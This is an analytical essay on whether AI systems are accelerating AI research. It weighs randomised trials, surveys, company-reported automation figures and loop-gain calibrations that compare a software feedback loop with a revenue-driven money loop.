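The time that training runs take is strong evidence against forecasts that AI will go from human level to vastly superhuman within days, but much weaker evidence against the claim that the software loop is faster than the hardware loop. If a new chip factory takes three years to build, the software loop could complete roughly seven to twelve rounds in that time, even if every round needed a training run as long as GPT-4.5's.

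### Tasks that are easy to check

AI research could also speed up without making AI much better at most other things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The core loop needs only the narrow ones. If AI is good at making training programs more efficient, and more efficient training makes it even better at this, the loop can sustain itself even if AI gets no better at other work, such as running a business.

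The two kinds of capability may diverge because AI learns most easily from tasks whose results can be checked quickly and reliably, such as programming and mathematics. A business strategy may take years to show results, and even then they may be due to luck.

Growth in broad capabilities can slow even while algorithmic progress accelerates. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows by 50 per cent in one year, 100 per cent in the next and 200 per cent in the third. If the elasticity of broad capabilities with respect to efficiency falls from 0.4 to 0.15 and then to 0.05, broad capabilities grow by roughly 18, 11 and 6 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if data for practical tasks became a bottleneck while AI was already better than people at optimising algorithms. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

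Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automated AI research would not quickly produce an AI that is superhuman at everything. AI systems get good at what they can practise, he writes, and for most tasks AI companies have nothing suitable for them to practise on. Programming is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself. Training text about negotiating or managing a company is mostly descriptions and advice, so a model may learn to write convincingly about these tasks without being able to do them.

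More efficient learning would not help if the relevant data did not exist. Reed argues that simulations might not help either, because automated researchers could not tell whether a simulation was realistic without trying the resulting AI in the real world. He points out that software project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular programming test. If automatic checks are unreliable even in programming, they are likely to be worse in fields where nobody can write a simple test. Some information about a market does not exist until customers respond to a product.

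Reed admits that his claim about the missing data is partly a guess. The strongest objection is that people also start unfamiliar jobs without practice and learn as they go. Automated researchers might develop a learning method that lets AI do the same, and a narrow system could then quickly acquire broad abilities. Cunningham and colleagues mention this possibility too. Reed doubts that researchers could tell a good general learning method from a bad one without testing it on a wide range of real problems. But they would need only enough varied tasks to show that the method works on new ones, not data on every job. Nobody has yet shown how varied those tasks would have to be.

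If Reed is right, broad progress would depend on putting AI to work in many industries and collecting the results. The generation time would include months or years of use by customers, who would also have to be willing to share their data. An acceleration limited to software and mathematics could still matter a great deal, since both are valuable in themselves. But it would bring in less money for chips than the same acceleration across all tasks, so it would strengthen the money loop less.

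## How much AI speeds up AI research now

AI companies already use their own models for much of their research, so it should be possible to measure how much this helps. The usual measure is uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply their users' output. An uplift of 1.5 means 50% more output.

The figure depends heavily on what counts as output. A programmer might finish individual tasks three times as fast with AI but produce only twice as much valuable work in a month, because some of the tasks weren't worth much. The programmer's company might improve its models only 20 per cent faster than it would without AI. The software loop depends on the company's overall pace, which is the hardest of the three to measure because there is no identical company doing the same research without AI to compare it with. Two METR researchers who helped write the paper by Cunningham and colleagues call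 the effect of more capable AI on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in their model.

### Controlled trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides who may use AI, or for which tasks, so a large difference in results is probably due to the AI. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an early trial in which programmers had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those who could use GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type, finished sooner by a statistically significant margin, according to *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a report on a later trial inside a company. But the early trial used only one small, self-contained task, while professional programmers often change large programs that they already know well.

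METR tested that kind of work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen open-source developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects on which they had worked for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI, which mostly meant Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet inside a code editor.

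Developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39 per cent, and experts in machine learning 38 per cent.

The slowdown finding is out of date because the tools have changed so much. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. But developers also misjudged AI's effect on their own working time by about 40 percentage points, believing it had sped them up when it had slowed them down. That finding is still relevant, because most later estimates of uplift rely on people's judgement of their own work.

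METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Tools from | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

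An 18 per cent saving means developers worked about 1.2 times as fast. Both later intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. METR still thinks the true speedup was probably larger than measured, because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

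A trial could greatly understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10 per cent of the time on six of them and 70 per cent on the other four. The average saving is 34 per cent, but if the developer submits only the first six, the trial measures 10 per cent.

Lower pay probably made the problem worse, since METR paid $150 an hour in the first trial and $50 in the second. Some developers also had trouble recording their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran. METR therefore treats its estimates as very weak evidence for the size of the change since early 2025. Trials of this design get less reliable as the tools improve, because fewer people are willing to work without them. Even a perfect trial of open-source programming would leave out much of what AI researchers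 do, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results.

### Surveys

Surveys don't require taking people's tools away, but they rely on what people believe. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. They included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. The survey distinguished the speed of their work from its value. For instance, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in a fraction of the usual time, which is a large gain in speed but adds little value if the display matters little to the project.

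The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Answers to three questions about value had lower medians, between 1.4 and 2. One was how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and another was how many copies of the respondent, all working without AI, an employer would have to hire as a replacement.

Even the figures for value are probably too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who like AI may have been more willing to answer. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could find the work that AI had supposedly improved for two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged themselves in the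 first trial, though they may have overcorrected.

Respondents estimated that AI gave them an uplift of 2x in March 2026 and, looking back, 1.3x in March 2025. Developers in METR's trial, however, worked more slowly with AI in early 2025. The two groups were different people doing different tasks, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but the difference is another reason to be cautious about the respondents' estimates.

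Anthropic's staff reported a larger gain. In March 2026 the company polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases. METR suspects that people who answer such questions compare how long their current tasks take with how long those tasks would take without AI. If so, the fourfold estimate measures speed, and it is closer to the threefold speed in METR's survey than to any of the figures for value.

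Speeding up a task can be worth less than the time it seems to save, as an example from Anthropic shows. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 corrections that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic says the work wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the company gained the value of the corrections rather than four years of an engineer's time. That value was presumably less than four years of an engineer's salary, or somebody would have done the work before.

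### What companies report about themselves

Companies could replace some of this guesswork with records of their work, but outsiders see only what the companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". All the figures in the table are self-reported.

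| Measure | Definition | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude | Share of the lines merged into Anthropic's codebase | Over 80% (May 2026) | Low single digits (before February 2025) |
| Code per engineer | Lines merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level (second quarter of 2026) | Constant from 2021 to 2024 |
| R&D Automation Index | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% (August 2026) | Under 1% (February 2026) |
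| Coding compute | Share of OpenAI's research compute that runs AI for internal coding | 100 times the level six months earlier (July 2026) | Not published |
| Agent work | Days of work by OpenAI's agents per day of human work | 3.1 (September 2026) | – |

Anthropic's first figure covers only merged code, which is code accepted into the version that everyone in the company uses, so it leaves out experiments and throwaway scripts. Anthropic's leaders have estimated that Claude's share would be 90 per cent or more if these were included. But the share only measures how much of the code Claude wrote. It could reach 100 per cent without any gain in productivity if engineers spent as long instructing Claude and checking its code as they once spent writing their own.

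Code per engineer is more informative because it measures people's output, though only in lines of code. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

#### Work that Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, covers more than code. As Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*, it rates different parts of the company's research on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from level 0, where AI is not involved, to level 5, where AI works without any human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, over 90 per cent of the work had reached at least level 3, and none of the measured areas had reached level 5.

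Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages. The company has also said that its own models did the rating. Small errors of judgement couldn't explain an increase from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, but this is an increase in AI's share of the work, and the speedup could be much smaller. If the work Claude leads took people no time, and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest.

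#### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system to which people can delegate clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system succeeds or how much help it needs. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

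OpenAI's agents do 3.1 days of work for every day that people work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI has quadrupled its research staff. People still decide what needs doing, and several agents then work on separate pieces of it.

OpenAI's coding compute is a different kind of evidence because it shows what the company gives up to use AI. OpenAI could have used the same chips for experiments or for paying customers. The share of compute used for coding has grown 100-fold, but it must have started at 1 per cent or less, so the growth rate exaggerates how much has changed. Cunningham and colleagues take the increase as a sign that AI has become dramatically more valuable in research. It shows that OpenAI expects AI to be valuable, but companies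 also pay for tools that turn out to disappoint them.

### When AI improves AI

AI's contributions to the methods that produce it are more direct evidence. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to speed up a program that trains a small AI model as much as possible, while the program still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

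The improvement from one model to the next is large, but a 52-fold speedup in real training is unlikely. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how much room for improvement the original program leaves. Companies have spent years making their real training programs efficient, so those programs leave much less room.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve shows how small the gain can be in practice. It uses Gemini, Google's family of language models, to propose changes to a program, then tests them automatically and builds on the best ones. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one of the calculations used to train Gemini 23 per cent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. This is an example of the software loop, because Gemini helped to speed up its own training. But the two percentages imply that the calculation took only about 5 per cent of the training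 time, so speeding it up could never have saved more than that.

Both cases have a goal that a computer can check. In a more open-ended AI safety project at Anthropic, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents proposed and tested their own ideas, shared what they found and reached 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

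#### Judgement

Anthropic still sees the largest gap between Claude and human researchers in choosing what to investigate. To measure this gap, the company collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It gave Claude the earlier part of each session and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the answer with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

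Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers chose badly, so these percentages do not mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20 per cent of the time. Always following Claude's advice would therefore help in some cases and hurt in others, and the net effect would depend on how often researchers choose badly. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence that the models are improving, because they were all tested on the same moments.

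Results from outside the companies are mixed as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies. In the first, by Si and colleagues (2025), reviewers rated research ideas from AI highly compared with ideas from people. The second, Trehan and Chopra's *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), describes four attempts to have AI do research on its own and reports weaknesses in both its taste and its execution. Results are similarly uneven in companies' own tests, where models do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but fail most of the complex debugging problems.

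Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. A benchmark problem comes with a stated goal and a way to mark the answer, but in real research people often have to supply both.

### From more code to faster research

Estimating a whole company's speedup from measurements of single tasks requires an assumption at each step. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who stresses that some of his colleagues disagree, starts from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per engineer. He assumes that researchers used to spend half of their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest model, a researcher's total output then increases by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

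Kwa finds that the estimate depends surprisingly little on how useful extra code is when everything else stays the same, because researchers adjust how they spend their time. If extra code is of little use by itself, they will code less and spend the time they save on other work, so an eightfold increase in code means that AI has made coding far faster and freed a lot of time. If extra code is very useful, they will spend more of their time coding, so the same increase requires a smaller speedup in coding. Across a wide range of assumptions, the estimate stays between about 2.75 and 2.9.

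In the extreme case, code is useless without a matching amount of thought and experiment. Even if AI wrote code instantly, researchers who stopped coding would have only twice as much time for everything else, so the output of useful code could at most double. The amount of code rose eightfold, which rules out this case unless researchers are producing a lot of code they do not need.

Counting lines of code may overstate how much useful work AI adds. Kwa gives examples from METR, where people have used AI to redo all of a project's statistics for a single check. AI also tends to use more lines for the same purpose. In METR's first trial, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. If that also holds at Anthropic, useful code there has risen only about 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI probably helping least with the most important code, and gets an uplift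 of between 1.8 and 2.1. He nevertheless thinks that coding agents alone probably give an uplift of more than 2, and his central estimate is about 2.5. Any help that AI gives with other work would add to that.

A company's research also depends on compute for experiments, which AI coding tools do not increase. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by compute to the power of 0.45. The table shows the results for each estimate of uplift, with compute held fixed.

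| Source of the estimate | Researcher uplift | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, lowest median for value | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| METR's survey, highest median for value | 2 | 1.5 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's staff poll | 4 | 2.1 |

The formula is a guess about how labour and compute combine, and estimates of how easily one can replace the other vary too widely to confirm it. But it explains why Anthropic can report very large gains for individual employees and still find that the company is not making progress twice as fast. In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview (the document that describes the model's tests and risks), Anthropic judged that AI was well short of producing a sustained doubling in its rate of progress, and that the gains were mostly in engineering, not research judgement. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models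 Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, in its August 2026 risk report, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster but did not yet believe the pace had doubled.

That fits every row of the table except the last, which is based on a question whose answer people probably overestimate. But it is a weak check, because Anthropic has not published how it reached its judgement. Anthropic also uses a doubling as a threshold in its risk assessments, so it has an interest in the answer.

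#### Where the gains go

Now that coding is faster, other parts of the work limit progress. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck, and that its staff have far more ideas and new tools than the company can pursue. It has responded with an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change. In a test on old code, this reviewer caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website for Claude. Automated review can therefore do some of the work, but people would still have to find most of the serious mistakes or accept more of them.

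Anthropic argues that even this division of labour would let progress compound. It says that most advances in AI come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is good at this kind of work. If people spent nearly all their time setting directions, each could steer many more projects. This is plausible for projects that need few chips. For projects that need many, a researcher running ten times as many projects would also need about ten times as many experiments.

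### The overall rate of progress

If AI already made research much faster, the capabilities of new models should be rising faster too. Anthropic thinks they are, because METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks models can complete, now doubles about every four months instead of every seven. But the timing does not fit the idea that AI's own research caused the speedup. According to Anthropic's figures, the time horizon of its models grew more than 20-fold in the year from March 2024, from about four minutes to an hour and a half, and then eightfold over the next year, to 12 hours. The first year's faster growth came before Claude wrote a significant share of Anthropic's code, and it coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

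The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no recent acceleration either. The best score rose by about 15 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, close to the average of 14 since the first reasoning models. Over the same period, the amount of code merged per Anthropic engineer rose from less than 2.5 times its old level to eight times that level.

The index could miss a modest acceleration in algorithmic progress. The relationship between compute and ECI scores that Cunningham and colleagues use implies that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points. If efficiency triples every year, better algorithms account for roughly half of the annual rise. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would add another 7 points a year, which Epoch AI's data would probably reveal within a year or so. Making it 30 per cent faster would add only 2 points. Claude Opus 4.8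 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so a 2-point difference could easily depend on which company happened to release a model that month.

The steady trend is therefore good evidence against a large acceleration so far, and is consistent with Anthropic's judgement. It doesn't rule out the smaller speedups in the upper half of the table, especially since those apply only to the most recent months.

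AI can be contributing to research even if the rate of progress stays steady. Companies have kept algorithmic progress going by increasing their research effort about threefold every year, and some of that increase now comes from AI. Kwa calculates that tripling compute, as companies do roughly every year, raises research effort by a factor of about 1.6. On his central estimate of uplift, coding agents have so far contributed about as much in total as one year's growth in compute. A contribution of that size can maintain the usual pace of progress, or raise it slightly, without noticeably changing the trend.

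The most recent gains have also had little time to show up in new models. Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research in February 2026, and OpenAI's coding compute grew 100-fold in the first half of the year. Because a model takes months to train and test after researchers settle on its design, much of the research behind the models of September 2026 dates from when AI was doing far less of the work.

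## The loops compared in numbers, and the evidence that would settle it

An uplift figure alone does not measure the strength of the software loop, which also depends on how much algorithms improve with extra research and how much models improve with better algorithms. Combining these two quantities with the uplift gives a loop gain, which can be compared with the threshold of 1 and with the gain of the money loop.

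### The software loop today

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers in their calibration:

loop gain = return to research × growth in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic efficiency.

Growth and efficiency are both on a natural logarithmic scale, so one unit of efficiency is a 2.7-fold improvement.

They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which sets the return to research at 1. For the last number, they compare models trained with different amounts of compute. A model trained with 2.7 times as much compute scores about 6.5 points higher on the ECI, and they assume that 2.7-fold better algorithms have the same effect. The gain therefore exceeds 1 if a model that scores one point higher raises its developer's research effort by more than about 15 per cent (1 ÷ 6.5).

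Nobody has measured how much uplift rises with each point, so Cunningham and colleagues infer it from the recent past. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. If uplift has since risen from 1 to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, it has grown by about 9 per cent per point (the logarithm of 4, divided by 16, is 0.087). That is well below 15 per cent, and the loop gain is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56.

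Even this is probably too high. Anthropic's staff may have overestimated their uplift, and that uplift applies only to people's work, while research also needs compute. The staff were also describing Mythos Preview, whereas the 16-point lead belongs to a different model, Opus 4.8. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

The table shows how the gain changes when Cunningham and colleagues' formula uses other estimates. They do not publish these variations. The first column of results keeps their assumptions, and each other column changes one of them.

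| Uplift over 16 ECI points | Original assumptions | Labour has an exponent of 0.55 in research | Research effort grows fivefold a year | Algorithms improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 2.5 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 1.18 |

The gain ranges from 0.08 to 1.18, which is too wide to be very informative. Only one entry exceeds 1, and it combines the highest uplift with the fastest algorithmic progress.

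#### Why tenfold progress changes less than it seems

That entry is also inconsistent with the trend in the ECI. If 2.7-fold better algorithms add 6.5 points, tenfold better algorithms add 15 points a year. Training compute that grows fivefold a year would add another 10, for a total of about 25, but the best score has risen by only 14 points a year. If algorithms really improve tenfold a year, each improvement must therefore add fewer points than the calibration assumes. (Threefold progress fits better but still gives nearly 18 points.)

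A better approach is to estimate both numbers from the same data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does this with the method behind the ECI. It uses three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with several sizes trained with the same methods, so differences within a generation show how much extra compute helps. It then attributes the remaining improvement in frontier models to better algorithms.

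The central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, but the range is from no improvement to 50-fold. Most of the uncertainty comes from how much capability improves with extra compute. If it improves little, better algorithms must have produced most of the observed progress, so the estimated efficiency gain is very large.

The two uncertainties partly cancel in the loop gain, which depends on how many points better algorithms add each year. On the paper's own scale, better algorithms add about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Judging from the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 on both scales, one unit is about 23 ECI points, so the central estimate is about 7 points a year, almost the same as in the original calibration. With a fourfold uplift and research effort that triples every year, the loop gain is 0.54, with a range of about 0.18 to 0.91,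 so it stays just below 1 even with the highest estimate of algorithmic progress.

#### An estimate that doesn't need a survey

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to use a company's spending to estimate how much better models add to research. A company can either use a better model or run more copies of the one it has. They infer from a 2023 study of the trade-off between training and running models that one more ECI point is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more copies. If the company spends its money well, the share of its research budget spent on running AI researchers measures how much extra copies add to research. Multiplying that share by the 15 to 30 per cent gives the growth in research effort per ECI point.

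If AI researchers account for a tenth of research spending, the loop gain is only 0.10 to 0.20. If an extra point is worth 30 per cent more copies, their share would have to be about half for the gain to reach 1. If an extra point is worth 15 per cent more copies, the gain would be slightly below 1 even if the whole budget were spent on them.

No company has published this share, although Cunningham and colleagues expect it is still low. The value of an extra point is also uncertain, because they derived it from studies of different tasks and model generations. But the method doesn't depend on what researchers believe about their own productivity, so agreement between the two estimates would be reassuring.

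The calibration leaves out another loop, in which AI finds cheaper ways to run models and a company uses the savings to run more AI researchers. The gain from this loop would add to the gain from the loop that works through better models. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is currently weak, because METR's agents stopped finding improvements to NanoGPT after a few thousand dollars of spending.

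#### The gain is probably rising

An average over 16 points may understate the current loop gain. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. According to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, the coding uplift reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The best ECI score normally rises by about 8 points in that time, so the survey results would imply a loop gain of 0.92.

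But the group adds that Mythos Preview was well ahead of the usual trend for Anthropic's models. It corrects for this by treating the seven months as about a year of normal progress, which reduces the gain to about 0.5.

The group describes growth in uplift by how long the excess over 1 takes to double. The corrected survey figures suggest about three and a half months, while one of the group's forecasters, partly deferring to colleagues, uses five. If the ECI keeps rising by 14 points a year and the return to research is 1, the long-run loop gain would be 0.77 with a doubling time of five months and 1.1 with three and a half. The gain reaches 1, the level at which the loop sustains itself, when the doubling time is just under four months, so a difference of a few weeks determines whether the loop ever gets there.

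In November 2026 the AI Futures Project said it expected an intelligence explosion in 2027. On the calibration's assumptions, an explosion that soon would require each ECI point to help research much more than it has on average since early 2025.

### The money loop on the same scale

Cunningham and colleagues calibrate only the software loop, but they also give a formula for loops that run through the economy. In the money loop, revenue pays for training compute, which improves models directly, and for research compute, which improves algorithms. The strengths of these two routes are

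training route = growth in revenue per ECI point × 6.5

research route = training route × return to research × compute's share of research spending.

The formula assumes that additions to compute rise in proportion to revenue. The estimates below use a return of 1 and a compute share of two thirds, the central guess of Ho and Whitfill. The estimates leave out the data that revenue pays for, because nobody has estimated how much it adds.

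*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, while Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. The last row of the table uses a very different measure, taken from a survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, in which over 5,000 executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by an average of 0.8 per cent over three years. All three rows assume that the ECI rises by 14 points a year.

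| Evidence | Growth | Training route | Research route | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue, August 2025 to August 2026 | 3.1-fold in a year | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | 9-fold in a year | 1.02 | 0.68 | 1.70 |
| Output of all firms, as executives expect | 0.8% in three years | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The company figures are upper estimates, because they attribute all revenue growth to better models. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled again in the first quarter of 2026, according to You and Bye. The same method would then imply a total gain of over 3. More likely, many customers started using tools that had already become good enough.

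The steady trend in the ECI also suggests these figures are too high. Adding OpenAI's money-loop gain of 0.87 to a software gain of 0.28 gives 1.15, which would mean AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. The index shows no such acceleration, although delays in the money loop could be hiding it. If only half of OpenAI's revenue growth came from better models, the money loop's gain would be 0.43, and the two gains would add up to 0.72.

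Investors make the estimate more uncertain in both directions, because their expectations can affect a company's budget more than its revenue does.

The loop's main limit is that AI companies cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely. If OpenAI's revenue kept tripling, it would reach about $9.7 trillion after five years, nearly a third of the current output of the American economy. Unless AI had by then made the economy much larger, the gain would fall towards the tiny figure for the whole economy in the last row. Cunningham and colleagues call this "running out of GDP".

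### Which loop is stronger

Both estimates contain the factor of 6.5, so their ratio doesn't depend on it. If the return to research is 1, the software loop is as strong as OpenAI's money loop when AI's uplift over 16 ECI points is about 8.5. If only half of the revenue growth came from better models, the two loops are equal at an uplift of about 2.9.

To be twice as strong as the money loop, the software loop would need an uplift of 8.5 on the more favourable assumption and over 70 on the other. Every current estimate of uplift is well below both. So the software loop may now have a higher gain than the money loop if Anthropic's staff are right about their productivity, but it isn't yet much stronger.

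The software loop's shorter generation time partly makes up for its lower gain. Suppose outside funding raises AI capability by one ECI point, and the loops then amplify that improvement. Assume a round takes six months in the software loop and two years in the money loop.

| Loop | Gain | Further improvement within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Software, with an uplift of 2 | 0.28 | 0.4 points |
| Software, with an uplift of 4 | 0.56 | 1.2 points |
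| Money, half of revenue growth due to better models | 0.43 | 0.4 points |
| Money, all of revenue growth due to better models | 0.87 | 0.9 points |

The software figures are too high, because they leave out the time that discoveries also take to build up after research effort rises. Even with these figures, the software loop returns between about half and three times as much as the money loop. That is a useful contribution, but far less than forecasts of very rapid progress require.

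If AI takes over all research and there is no shortage of compute for experiments, the software loop's gain would equal the return to research. Consistent estimates of that return range from roughly 1 to 1.6, and better AI researchers could raise it further. On most of these assumptions, the software loop would then have a higher gain than the money loop, and much shorter rounds.

But Ho and Whitfill calculate that a fixed supply of compute for experiments would greatly weaken this result. They estimate the return to research at OpenAI from continuous yearly growth rates of 1.3 for compute spending, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for algorithmic efficiency. They give compute two thirds of the weight, so research effort grows at 1.15 a year and the return is about 0.96. If the number of experiments stays fixed and labour contributes only the remaining third, the gain of a fully automated loop falls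 to 0.32.

The same adjustment brings their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models below 1. If better algorithms let the same chips run more useful experiments, as Forethought argues, most of the reduction disappears. On this evidence, full automation might make the software loop several times stronger or hardly change its strength.

### Measurements that could change the answer

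Estimates of the software loop depend most on how much each new model adds to research, how quickly efficiency and research effort grow, and how well AI labour can replace experiments. The money loop depends most on how revenue and investment respond to better models. Companies could measure all of these much better than outsiders can.

#### Comparing successive models

Cunningham and colleagues ask for randomised trials that measure the benefit of extra capability rather than of having AI at all. A company could randomly assign an older or a newer model to each research project. If the models were 10 ECI points apart, the newer one would need to multiply research output by about 4.7 to reach the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Growth of 9 per cent per point would multiply output by 2.4, and the growth implied by an uplift of 2 would multiply it by 1.5. These results differ enough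 for a moderately large trial to distinguish them.

This design should also avoid some of the problems in METR's later trial, since fewer people would refuse to use last year's model than would refuse to work without AI. But the models can't be too similar. Epoch AI gives o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, a score of 137 with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 133 to 138, so a difference of one or two points could be an error in the scores.

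The hardest part is choosing what to measure. Counting finished tasks or lines of code would repeat the mistakes of earlier studies. A better measure is how much a team reduces the compute needed to train a model, with the same budget for experiments. The company would also have to repeat the trial with each generation of models, since later ones may help more per point. Burtsev likewise calls for estimates across successive development cycles.

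*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes comparing teams of people, teams of AI systems, and mixed teams on research tasks. This would show where people are still necessary, but the result would depend on the tasks chosen. Clearly defined work that is easy to divide favours AI alone, while long and ambiguous problems favour mixed teams.

Trials are expensive, so surveys will remain useful. Chan and colleagues suggest asking researchers about separate tasks, such as designing experiments and reviewing results, instead of their overall productivity. They warn that people may stop counting the gain from a task that AI has fully taken over, because they no longer think of it as part of their job.

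#### Labour and experiments

Ho and Whitfill propose testing whether compute limits research by randomly giving researchers different compute budgets and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour as well, and replacing some of the people with AI systems to reduce the cost. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

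Doubling labour is too small a change to settle the question, though. Suppose labour and compute start with equal shares of spending. If their elasticity of substitution is 1, twice the labour with the same compute raises research effort by 41 per cent. If it is 0.5, effort rises by 33 per cent. Few experiments could detect that difference, and a manager's guess would be too imprecise to show it. With ten times the labour, effort would rise 3.2-fold in the first case and 1.8-fold in the second. Experiments therefore need very large differences in labour, which are affordable only with AI researchers.

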